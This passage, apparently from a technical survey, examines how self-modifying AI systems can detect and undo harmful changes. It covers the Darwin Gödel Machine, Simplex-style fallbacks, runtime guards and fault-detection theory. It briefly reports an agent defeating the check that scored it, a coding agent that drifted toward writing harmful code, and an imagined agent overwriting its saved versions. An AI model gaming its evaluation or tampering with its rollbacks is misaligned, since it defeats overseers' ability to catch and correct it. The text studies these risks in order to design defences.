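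This design could make harm easier to trace than the success-story algorithm does. Each rating applies to one small piece, so the system can drop an old piece that has started to fail and keep the newer ones. Undoing a change is also simpler, because the system can remove an addition without needing a saved copy of what it replaced. Steunebrink's example of a working system is AERA, a control architecture that grows from a small seed of code and learns continuously. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), a technical report with the same title as the talk, describes its design. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber call AERA a proof of concept and expect better systems to replace it.

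Small, additive changes can still do serious harm. The lessons that made Shao and colleagues' coding agent more willing to write harmful code were short pieces of text that were easy to delete. A system that rated the lessons only by programming success might well have phased them in.

Steunebrink proposes teaching the system as well as rating its changes. People would raise it from limited beginnings and test it under pressure to see whether it understands ethical constraints and follows them. They would have to finish before the system could stop anyone from switching it off, because he thinks a system much more powerful than people can be controlled only by itself. He and Yudkowsky disagree about proof, but both expect outside correction to stop working at some point. After that, harmful changes would be undone only if the system wanted to undo them.

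### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, developed by the company Sakana AI with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, brought trial and selection to agents built on language models. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls the original Gödel machine's reliance on proof impractical. The new machine uses scores on programming tests instead.

The software starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model with frozen weights and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. It then repeats a cycle 80 times. In each cycle, the software picks a parent from an archive of agents, and a second model usually reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes an improvement. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, and this copy is the child. The software tests the child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if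 the child can still edit code. The strongest agents are tested on 200 tasks in all. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the formula for choosing parents. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where s is its score, c is the number of its children, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% gets about 0.05. Once the stronger agent has nine children, its weight has also dropped to 0.05. The software thus favours good agents but keeps returning to neglected ones.

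In this scheme, the old version stays in the archive, so it never needs to be restored. Versions with bad changes tend to have fewer descendants. The archive also protects changes that look bad at first. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a rule that immediately undid every drop in score would have ended that lineage.

The best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of repair jobs from real Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains also held when Zhang, Hu and colleagues switched the language model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the first agent scored 19.0% and the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%.

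In another run, the system had no archive, so each working child replaced its parent even if it was no better. According to Rong He's analysis of the public logs, the best SWE-bench score in that run was 23.3%.

The individual edits in the same logs were poor. In the main SWE-bench run, only 49% of attempts produced a working agent, and a typical edit that did so repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Across 145 edits from six runs, agents repaired the failure that had prompted the edit 8.3% of the time and their parent's other failures 11.6% of the time, so there is no sign that being shown a failure made them more likely to fix it.

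Rong He then simulated runs in which the average edit had no effect on the score. With an archive, selection alone produced a median best score of 51%, close to the real 50%. Without an archive, the simulation reached 24%, close to the real 23.3%. The simulation's settings come from the same logs, and it doesn't rule out other explanations, but it shows that selection could account for the whole gain.

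This strongly supports the post-hoc view, because it means that a system can improve a great deal without being able to tell in advance which of its changes are good. It also shows that a total score can hide damage. An edit that repairs seven tasks and breaks six counts as progress, even if one of the six was the task users cared about most.

### What the successors changed

The software that picks parents has to select agents that will lead to better ones, and an agent's benchmark score turned out to be a poor predictor of this. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, presented at a conference in 2026, therefore estimates an agent's promise from the scores of its descendants. The success-story algorithm similarly evaluated a change by everything that followed it.

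In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns a failure into instructions for the next edit, and the agents couldn't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure part of the program that the agents rewrite, which let the method work outside programming. On one task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the new system's median score on unseen papers was 0.71 out of 1 after 100 rounds. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0. A version that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand scored 0.59, which was not statistically significantly different from the new system's score. Part of the improvement came from learning to give answers in the required format, which the first agent failed to do.

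Better improvement procedures also carried over to new tasks. The researchers used procedures that had evolved on paper review and robotics, without further changes, to build agents that grade mathematics solutions. The median score rose from 0 to 0.62 in 50 rounds, while the original procedure made no progress. A harmful change to such a procedure might spread in the same way, since the procedure shapes every version it produces.

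Some of these agents also built monitoring tools for themselves. One wrote code to track scores across generations and kept notes on what had worked. In one note, it recorded that its accuracy on paper review had fallen from 61% to 52% and that it was now accepting 94% of papers. It attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous generation. The agent had completed two of the four steps in undoing a harmful change: noticing the harm and naming a likely cause. It then wrote new reviewing instructions instead of restoring the old ones.

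In the main experiments, the agents could not change how the software evaluated them or chose parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that keeping these parts fixed improves stability and safety but limits how far the system can modify itself. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) presents as preliminary work, gives up part of this protection by letting the evaluators evolve together with the agents. A rising score can then mean either that the agent has improved or that the evaluator has become more lenient. To tell which, somebody has to keep an early evaluator and test the new agents on it.

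### What has to be true for undoing to work

A system can undo a harmful change only if its evaluation measures the harm. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that changes made only to raise a benchmark score could introduce security holes, and that the problem could grow over generations if the benchmark leaves out safety. In one run, the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated the check that was supposed to score it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest adding safety to the evaluation, but people would still have to think of a harm before they could test for it. People writing axioms face the same difficulty, but tests require less specification. Shao and colleagues needed only examples of harmful requests, not a formal definition of harmful code.

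The harm also has to show up in time. Suppose a learner earns 0.5 per step for 1,000 steps, makes a single change, and earns 0.7 per step for the next 9,000. Then a hidden fault in the change cuts the reward to 0.3 per step. The success-story algorithm keeps the change until the average reward since the change has fallen to 0.5, which takes another 9,000 steps. The longer and better a change has performed, the more slowly the algorithm reacts when the change goes wrong. A designer could use only recent rewards, but then chance variation would cause more false alarms. Statistical acceptance rules try to control this trade-off.

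Finally, the stack and the program that reads it have to stay intact. In the 1997 experiments, the stack was safe because the learner's small programming language had no instruction that could write to it. An agent that can run any command on a computer has no such limit, so its designers have to add one. The Darwin Gödel Machine confined its agents to isolated environments and kept the selection procedure out of the code they could edit, much as MOSS protects its supervisor. Experience-based AI would include built-in drives that the system can't delete, but Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber admit that careful programming can't prevent a system from getting around these drives by altering its own hardware.

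An agent that could write to its own archive might replace every saved version with a copy of its latest one. The software could still detect a decline, but it would have no better version to restore. Preventing this requires only that the agent can never write to certain files, which people can prove without predicting whether the agent's changes are good.

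## The case for proving only the monitor and the fallback

A small proof can make a large, unproved program safe to use. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with sorting. Bubble sort is slow but simple enough to prove correct, while a much faster sorting program may be impossible for anyone to verify. Sha would run the fast program first, allowing it to rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and requiring it to finish by a deadline. A short verified program then checks that the items are in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, whatever the fast program contains, and Sha notes that this would be true even if a person did the sorting in its place.

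The middle view between proof-first and post-hoc evaluation applies the same idea to self-modifying systems by requiring proofs only for the monitor and the fallback. Unlike a Gödel machine, which needs a proof for each rewrite, the fast sorter could rewrite itself every hour without a new one.

### Recovery blocks

The computer scientist Brian Randell introduced a general form of this arrangement, the *recovery block*, in 1975 in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (reprinted 1978). Randell wanted programs to survive mistakes in their own design as well as broken hardware. A recovery block is a section of a program with a test and, usually, at least one spare version. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, describes how it runs:

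1. The computer marks the current state as a recovery point. From then on, it saves the old value of any outside variable just before the block first changes it.
2. It runs the primary version.
3. It applies an *acceptance test* to the result.
4. If the result passes, the program moves on. If it fails, or if the primary version crashes or runs out of time, the computer restores the saved values, runs an alternate version and applies the same test.
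5. If every version fails, the whole block has failed, and any larger block around it restores its own earlier state.

The computer doesn't need to isolate the fault, because restoring the saved values removes everything the faulty version did.

NASA staff suggested using recovery blocks to improve flight-control software safely. Engineers would first prove a simple version correct, even if it gave a rough ride or wasted fuel. Improved versions could then run as the primary, while the proved version and its acceptance test stayed in place permanently. A self-modifying system could treat its own rewrites the same way.

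The protection depends on the test. Melliar-Smith's report includes a sorting program whose test takes less computation than Sha's. It checks only that the items are in order and that their sum hasn't changed, so a faulty program that turned 3, 1, 2 into 2, 2, 2 would pass.

Melliar-Smith also estimated how much a recovery block helps. Let f be the chance of an ordinary programming error, g the chance that the acceptance test misses it, and F the chance of a design error that affects every version and the test alike. For a single block, the chance of an undetected error is roughly:

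- without a recovery block: f + F
- with a recovery block: gf + F

Suppose f is 1 in 1,000, g is 1 in 100 and F is 1 in 10,000. The recovery block reduces the chance of an undetected error from 11 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from F. A better test or a third version would barely help. Thorough checking before release mostly removes ordinary errors, so Melliar-Smith expected shared errors to dominate in finished flight software. He concluded that recovery blocks alone could not make the software reliable enough. Researchers later studied shared errors in experiments on programmers' self-checks.

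Recovery blocks also require a state that the computer can restore. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, recall the "domino effect", in which several interacting programs roll back without coordination after one error and lose all ability to recover. Physical systems are even harder to restore, because a computer can reset its memory but can't put an aircraft back where it was ten seconds ago.

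### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture keeps a physical system in states where a trusted controller can safely take over, so nobody needs to restore an earlier state. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, designed it for upgrading control software while it runs. They describe a factory line manager who refused to install a process that researchers had shown to be better in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

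Running copies of the software on several computers and following the majority doesn't solve this problem. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the copies, the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority, the system follows the new version, including any bugs.

The Simplex architecture combines a new, unverified controller, a simpler verified controller that serves as the fallback, and a *decision module* that chooses which one is in charge. The two controllers can give different commands as long as both meet the same safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare them to the pressurised air in an aircraft cabin and an oxygen mask, either of which keeps passengers alive. The fallback doesn't have to do the new controller's whole job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that the fallback can maintain or recover safety.

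A new controller first runs alongside the old one, receiving live data while the system monitors its commands without using them. Once its output has settled, the system puts it in charge. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an upside-down pendulum while members of the audience rewrote the controller. They could insert any bug they liked, and according to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a process used in making semiconductors.

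A decision module often can't determine whether a command is the best one, or even a correct one. Sha's rule is to reject a command if it might lead to a state that the fallback can't handle, and otherwise to allow it. His example is the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and a secondary controller that uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747. This fallback is trusted largely because those laws had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

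### Computing the recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of situations from which the fallback can still bring the system back to safety. It excludes some situations in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second hasn't hit anything, but no fallback can stop it in time.

For simple systems, engineers can calculate at least part of this region. Suppose the temperature of a chemical reactor is x degrees above its target. Heat speeds up the reaction, so without control the difference grows by x degrees per minute. A heating and cooling unit can change the temperature by up to 10 degrees per minute in either direction, written u:

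dx/dt = x + u

The fallback sets u = −2x. This gives dx/dt = −x, so the difference x shrinks towards zero. The unit can deliver 2x only while x is between −5 and 5. If damage starts at 8 degrees from the target, that range is safe, and the fallback keeps x within it, so the range is recoverable.

Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, describe the method for systems with several variables. Engineers approximate the system as dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x is now a list of measurements and A and B are matrices. The fallback sets u = Kx. An optimisation program looks for a K and a matrix P such that the quantity xᵀPx, which behaves like energy, always falls while the fallback is in control. For a fixed K, this means solving the Lyapunov equation, which Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction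 from Design-Time Identification*, give in this form, with M standing for A + BK:

MᵀP + PM = −Q

P and Q must be positive definite, which means that xᵀPx and xᵀQx are above zero unless x is zero. The program also scales P so that every state with xᵀPx < 1 meets the safety limits and needs only commands that the equipment can deliver. These states form an ellipsoid, and the fallback can't carry the system out of it because leaving would require the energy to rise. In the reactor, P is 1/25 and the region is x²/25 < 1, or x between −5 and 5. Engineers have used this method for automated landing manoeuvres of an F-16 fighter jet.

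Full cooling would bring the reactor back from anything below 10 degrees, so the whole range up to the 8-degree limit is recoverable, but the calculation finds only part of it. A decision module that uses the smaller range is safe, but it will sometimes take control away from a new controller that was doing well.

### A braking example

Suppose that an untrusted program drives a car at 20 m/s towards an obstacle and that the fallback can brake at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is:

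v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m

If the monitor has a detection delay of half a second, the car travels another 10 m before it starts to brake, so control must pass to the fallback when the obstacle is 50 m away.

This assumes the untrusted program keeps the car's speed constant during the delay. If the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², a bad program could bring it to 21.5 m/s before the fallback takes over, and the distance needed rises to about 57 m. The decision module has to allow for the worst the program could do. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to do this, which is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how far the state can change in one time step. Another way is to predict what would happen if the untrusted program ran for one more step and the fallback ran from then on. If any possible outcome is unsafe, the fallback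 takes over immediately.

The calculation doesn't depend on the driving program's code or training. An AI system could rewrite the program a thousand times without changing the 57 m switching distance, so the risk of hitting an obstacle doesn't accumulate with each change.

The calculation depends on facts about the car and the road. If a wet road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², a car that holds its speed during the delay needs 90 m to stop. A monitor designed for dry roads would still hand over control at 50 m, as its designers had proved it would, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

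### What the proof has to cover

Sha lists three properties to prove. Faults in the untrusted software must not be able to corrupt the fallback or the software that switches to it. The fallback must always run on time. It must also work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for.

Abdi and colleagues note that in the original Simplex design, a fault in the operating system could crash the fallback or the decision module, even if both were free of errors. They solve this by restarting the whole computer. A hardware timer triggers the restart unless a verified program keeps confirming that the safety tasks have finished on time. The computer then loads a fresh copy of all its software from memory that running programs can't change. The restart has to be quick enough that the safety tasks still meet their deadlines.

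For a self-modifying system, this is a rollback that needs no help from the modified software. But it responds only to missed deadlines, and Abdi and colleagues assume that faults never alter the sensor readings or what the fallback and decision module compute.

Designers can also prove less in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) describes a version of Simplex for cyber-physical systems (machines under computer control) that uses checks during operation, so designers don't have to verify the fallback controller beforehand.

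### Runtime assurance on learned controllers

*Runtime assurance* means supervising an unverified controller while it operates and overriding it when necessary. Some forms switch to a fallback, as Simplex does, and others correct individual commands.

In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind on a simulated drone. A neural network steered the drone through narrow mazes by proposing an acceleration ten times a second. If the proposal was outside the set of accelerations that would keep the drone in mapped free space, a safety layer replaced it with a nearby one inside the set. Findeisen and colleagues proved that the layer's output is always in the set, whatever the network proposes.

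In 72 mazes, a drone controlled by a network trained on a small set of examples hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. With the safety layer added to the same network, it hit none. Before training, the drone hit a wall on every flight without the layer. The layer prevented all of those collisions, but none of the protected flights reached the goal.

In the test most relevant to self-modification, the network's weights changed during flight. About two thirds of the protected network's proposed accelerations broke the constraint, but every acceleration the drone carried out satisfied it. Without the layer, the drone hit walls in nearly all flights. The proof held while the controller was changing, although Findeisen and colleagues had designed the training procedure that changed it.

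Across the 72 mazes, fewer flights reached the goal with the protective layer than without it. In one case, the layer stopped the drone at a bend, and the drone never left because the network kept proposing the same move. On some flights, sideways gusts pushed the drone out of its planned region of free space even though every command met the constraint. The proof does not cover such disturbances.

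Runtime assurance also works on real machines. Jäger and colleagues used a Simplex design on a wheeled robot whose main controller had learned by imitating examples. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, which was less than a tenth of the time between commands. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used a modified F-16 to test a system that blends a pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre. Over five flights in September 2024, the system passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The g-force still exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond to commands. The pilot was human, so the tests support the method but don't show how well it would work with an AI pilot.

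Overriding a learned controller can also fail to help. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two ways of protecting small drones with learned collision-avoidance controllers when satellite navigation was unreliable. Restricting the drones' actions did not measurably improve safety. Giving the controllers a worst-case estimate of the situation and letting them respond reduced near mid-air collisions by 90%. The controllers had learned avoidance manoeuvres that took several steps, and the restriction interrupted them because it was based only on the next step.

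### Agents that act on the internet

Singletary and colleagues say their system needs a model of how the aircraft moves, a mathematical definition of safety, and a backup manoeuvre. Their model describes the aircraft with eight numbers, including altitude, position and roll angle. Safety means staying within set limits on altitude, location and g-force. The backup is a level 180-degree turn. Even for aircraft, calculating the recoverable region exactly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

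Nobody has a general form of the model, the definition of safety or the fallback for an agent acting on the internet. The model would have to predict how other people and programs will respond to the agent's messages, purchases and code. The definition of safety would have to distinguish an email that answers a supplier's question from one that gives away a trade secret, and the difference may depend on a contract that the monitor doesn't have. Stopping may not be a safe fallback. If an agent has cancelled a traveller's old flight but hasn't yet booked the new one, stopping leaves the traveller without a ticket.

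Without a model, designers can't work out how early the monitor must step in (the equivalent of the 50 m in the braking example), or whether some harmless-looking action has already taken the agent outside the recoverable region.

Melliar-Smith's 1983 report deliberately excludes from its definition of a system any that can determine their own goals and algorithms, because people didn't understand such systems well enough to consider their reliability. Engineers now understand much more about learned controllers, but *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says that the switching rule still needs a new design for each use.

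Work on language models offers weaker guarantees. *ADMITBench* (2026) treats a language model as an untrusted adviser to an industrial plant and has an independent program check the model's suggestions, but it doesn't claim the formal guarantees of runtime assurance. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for AI agents' proposed changes to cloud systems. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change is a mistake remains probabilistic.

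### Guarding narrow properties

Supporters of the middle view can reply that a guard doesn't need a model of the whole internet to prevent one kind of harm. Suppose an agent may spend up to £1,000. A small program outside the agent holds the only means of payment and refuses any payment that would take the total above that limit. Its model of the world only has to track total spending, its definition of safety is staying within the limit, and its fallback is to refuse the payment. Designers could prove such a program correct, and the proof would remain valid however the agent rewrote itself.

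The guard checks each payment before it is made, so there is no detection delay. If the guard only checked the bank statement, and the agent could make three payments of £100 before the first one appeared, the guard would have to block further spending once the statement showed £700, by the same calculation as for the car.

Similar guards could stop an agent from writing to its saved versions, reaching computers outside an approved list, or changing the monitor. Each of these rules can be stated exactly, and the actions it covers pass through a point the designers control. A guard can also cover more complex tasks if people already have a trusted way to do the calculation. *GURU* (2026) applies the Simplex design to a hierarchy of AI agents for engineering work. Validated programs, such as solvers and collision-avoidance algorithms, act as the fallback, and a rules engine determines when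 to use them.

For more open-ended work, the natural fallback is an earlier version of the agent, which is usually another unproved language-model system. Designers can prove that the switch to it will work, but they have to judge its behavior by its record, as Boeing did with the 747's control laws. That record may not cover the situation the newer version has created.

A narrow guard also leaves all other harms for other methods to handle. Melliar-Smith compared testing, proof and recovery blocks and found that the only assumption all three share is that the specification is correct. Once engineers are satisfied with the specification, he recommends using all three, because each can catch errors the others miss. A coding agent could follow this advice by using a proved guard to protect its backups and limit its spending, and statistical gates to decide which changes to keep. Shao and colleagues'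 agent became more willing to write harmful code because of programming lessons it had stored. Those lessons would not have broken either of the guard's rules, so only tests of the agent's behaviour could have led the system to remove them.

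## What fault detection in control engineering can and cannot find

A guard can block a payment without any information about the agent that requested it. Where no guard applies, a person or a monitor has to detect that the system has gone wrong. Control engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mainly by comparing a machine's behavior with the predictions of a model of the fault-free machine. The theory behind this method includes conditions a fault must meet for any monitor to detect it, and a limit on how soon a monitor can raise the alarm.

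### A tank with a leak

Consider a water tank that a pump fills and an outlet drains. Each minute the outlet releases a tenth of the water, and the pump adds enough to raise the level by u centimetres. If x is the level, the model is:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t)

With the pump set to 5, the level settles at 50 cm, where the outlet releases as much as the pump adds. One sensor measures the level, y₁, and a second measures the outflow, y₂, which should be 0.1x.

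Now a crack opens and lets out another 2 cm a minute. A monitor handles it in four steps:

1. The model predicts the next level from the last reading and the pump setting: 0.9 × 50 + 5 = 50.
2. The sensor reads 48. The monitor subtracts the prediction, which leaves a residual of −2.
3. The monitor compares the residual with a threshold and raises the alarm if the residual is beyond it.
4. It compares this residual with others to work out the cause.

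The pump setting matters in the first step because an automatic controller can hide the leak from anyone watching only the level. If the controller responds to the leak by raising the pump to 7, the level stays at 50. But the model predicts 52 for that pump setting, so the residual is still −2.

Engineers form residuals in two main ways. A *parity equation* relates measured quantities that should balance while the machine is healthy. Here it is y₁(t) − 0.9y₁(t−1) − u(t−1) = 0, and whatever is left over is the residual. An *observer* is a simulation of the machine that runs alongside it and takes regular corrections from the sensors. If x̂ is the simulated level, then:

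x̂(t+1) = 0.9x̂(t) + u(t) + L(y₁(t) − x̂(t))

The residual is y₁ − x̂, and L sets the strength of the correction. With L = 0.9, the observer gives the same residual as the parity equation. With L = 0.4, the leak produces residuals of −2, −3 and −3.5, approaching −4. With L = 0, the simulation doesn't use the sensor, and the residual drifts to −20. A weaker correction makes a lasting fault easier to see, but errors in the model build up in the same way. *Active Fault Tolerant Control of Grid-Connected DER* (2018) gives a practical reason for choosing an observer. In continuous time, the balancing equations require the rates of change of the measurements, which sensors don't supply.

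The European XFEL, a large X-ray laser, uses parity equations to monitor its accelerator. The residual of a real machine is never exactly zero, because unmeasurable disturbances also affect it (*Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method*, 2022). The alarm threshold has to allow for these disturbances. Suppose unevenness in the pump's flow gives the tank's parity residual a standard deviation of 1 cm, independently from minute to minute. An alarm at −3 cm would go off by chance about twice a day, and the leak would trigger it after 6 minutes on average. Moving the threshold to −3.7 cm would reduce false alarms to about one a week but raise the average detection time to 23 minutes.

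### Which faults a monitor can detect and isolate

One residual is rarely enough to find the cause. The tank's two sensors allow three parity equations:

- A predicts the level from the last level and the pump setting.
- B compares the measured outflow with a tenth of the measured level.
- C predicts the outflow from the last outflow and the pump setting.

The table gives the values that the three residuals settle at under different faults, leaving out the noise.

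| Fault | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of 2 cm a minute | −2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Pump delivers 2 cm a minute too little | −2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Level sensor reads 10 cm high | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Outflow meter reads 1 cm a minute high | 0 | +1 | +0.1 |
| Emergency drain valve has rusted shut | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern of zero and non-zero values in a row is the fault's *signature*. A fault must affect at least one residual to be detectable, and must have a different signature from every other fault to be isolable (Varga, 2017, *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*).

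The fault in the rusted valve is not detectable during normal operation. Nobody opens an emergency drain then, so every reading is the same as in a healthy tank. Only a deliberate test of the valve would reveal the fault.

The monitor can detect both the leak and the weak pump, but it can't isolate either one, because water that escapes through a crack has the same effect on both sensors as water that never arrived. Better analysis of the same readings wouldn't separate the two faults, but a flow meter on the pump's pipe would, because it would read 5 with a leak and 3 with a weak pump.

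Disturbances can also make a fault undetectable. Varga's formal condition is

rank [G_d G_f] > rank G_d

where G_d describes how unknown disturbances affect the measurements and G_f describes how the fault does. In words, the fault must leave some trace that no combination of disturbances could produce. If the tank stands in the sun and loses an unknown amount of water to evaporation, any leak could be evaporation. A monitor designed to ignore the evaporation would ignore the leak too.

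Some lasting faults show up in a residual only briefly. Suppose a second pump replaces the outlet and empties the tank at a fixed rate, and the level sensor starts reading 10 cm high. Residual A jumps to +10 for one minute and then returns to zero, because every later prediction starts from a reading with the same error. Varga calls a fault *strongly* detectable only if a lasting fault has a lasting effect on the residual.

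*Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (Jung, 2019) illustrates several of these difficulties with a simulation of two connected tanks. Jung had no exact equations for the tanks, so he trained seven small neural networks on data from normal operation and used their prediction errors as residuals. He then simulated a leak in the first tank. Two residuals reacted, which narrowed the cause to that tank's water balance or the sensor on its outflow. A third residual should also have reacted but did not, possibly because its network was too inaccurate. The observed pattern therefore matched no signature exactly, and a monitor that required an exact match would have found no cause.

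For a blocked outlet on the second tank, the method again left two candidates. Another residual jumped when the blockage began and then returned to normal. An alarm during that jump would have left the outlet as the only candidate.

Jung's networks needed no examples of faults, which helps when a machine may fail in ways nobody has listed. But he does not expect the predictions to be accurate under operating conditions missing from the training data. A large residual may therefore reflect new conditions rather than a fault.

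### How soon an alarm can come

A threshold applied to each reading separately ignores evidence that builds up across readings. A leak of 0.5 cm a minute shifts the tank's residual by half a standard deviation. A threshold that gives one false alarm per 10,000 readings, or about one a week, takes 26 hours on average to detect this leak, even though the leak lowers every reading slightly.

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds the evidence up. After each reading it updates a score S:

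S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln(p₁/p₀))

Here p₁ is the probability of the reading if the fault is present, and p₀ is its probability if not. Readings that fit the fault better raise the score S, and others lower it, though never below zero. The alarm goes off when S reaches a chosen threshold b. For the small leak, a reading with residual r adds −0.5r − 0.125 to S, which averages −0.125 in a healthy tank and +0.125 in a leaking one. With the same rate of false alarms as before, CUSUM finds the leak after about 49 minutes instead of 26 hours.

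The floor at zero prevents a long healthy period from offsetting the evidence of a later fault. The success-story algorithm has no such floor, so it reacts slowly when a long-successful change goes wrong.

According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of his work, Gary Lorden developed the first theory of the best possible worst-case delay in 1971. Take all the rules that run for at least γ steps on average before a false alarm. Lorden showed that none of them can have a worst-case average delay much below:

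ln γ / D

D is the average information per observation, the mean of ln(p₁/p₀) once the fault is present. CUSUM comes close to this bound. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), as the alarm threshold b rises, CUSUM's time between false alarms grows like eᵇ, while its delay grows like b/D. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion when both probability distributions are known.

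If the noise follows a bell curve and the fault shifts the average by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. The table gives the detection delay at a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 steps. Lorden's formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, so the last column gives a closer estimate for CUSUM. It comes from a standard approximation that treats the score as a continuous random walk.

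| Shift, in standard deviations | Information per step, D | Delay by Lorden's formula | Closer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 steps | 15 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 steps | 49 steps |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 460 steps | 217 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,840 steps | 605 steps |

For a shift of one standard deviation, cutting false alarms from one per 10,000 steps to one per million raises the formula's delay only from 18 steps to 28. Small shifts take much longer to detect, because the information per step is proportional to the square of the shift. If harm per step is proportional to the shift, small shifts also do more total harm before the alarm. By the closer estimate, a shift of 0.1 does four times as much as a shift of 1.

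These figures assume the designers know how readings behave with and without the fault. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls this assumption extremely oversimplified for practical use. Designers who tune CUSUM to the wrong size of fault will wait longer for an alarm than the table shows.

Detectors of false claims in language model output can be much slower than the bound. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model produces between the start of a false claim and the alarm. It estimated D at 3.5 from 33 measurements per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the false passages they caught. False passages averaged about 11 tokens, so the alarm tended to come as the passage ended.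 Every detector also missed more than two thirds of the places where a false passage started.

Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detectors' scores, which used less than a quarter of the information in the measurements. The minimum of 1.3 tokens is uncertain because he calculated it from a bell-curve model that fits these measurements poorly.

A monitor can also recognise a failure accurately but too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied responses in which a language model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches the length limit. A rule based only on response length separated failed responses from healthy ones almost perfectly, but it raised the alarm at the last token. Probes that read the model's internal activity warned before most of the loops in two of three models, typically 137 to 232 tokens ahead. In the third model, they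 mostly reacted after the loop had started. Similarly, an alarm in a self-modifying system comes too late if the last good checkpoint is already gone.

### The loss of the Hitomi satellite

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray observatory, broke apart in orbit on 26 March 2016, 38 days after its launch. According to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*, it had cost $273 million. Japan's space agency, JAXA, reconstructed the events from simulations and the last data it received, and described them in its *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016).

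Hitomi tracked its direction with gyroscopes and a star tracker, a camera that measures direction from the positions of stars. The gyroscopes were fast but had a small steady error, so a direction calculated from them alone would drift. The control software ran a Kalman filter, a type of observer, which used the star tracker's readings to estimate and correct for the gyroscopes' error.

At about 4:10 a.m. Japanese time, the filter restarted after a planned turn. The designers had made it react strongly to its first readings so that observations could resume quickly. The estimated error normally jumped then and fell as more star data arrived. This time the star tracker apparently lost its lock almost at once, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour. The software calculated that the satellite was turning when it was not, and used the reaction wheels, heavy spinning wheels that turn a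 satellite, to counter the rotation. This made the satellite start rotating.

The star tracker soon recovered and gave the correct direction, but by then its reading differed from the software's estimate by more than one degree. At 21.7 degrees an hour, a difference that large builds up in less than three minutes. The designers had programmed the software to treat any difference above one degree as a tracker fault, because the tracker sometimes gave noisy readings. The software kept rejecting correct readings for almost six hours.

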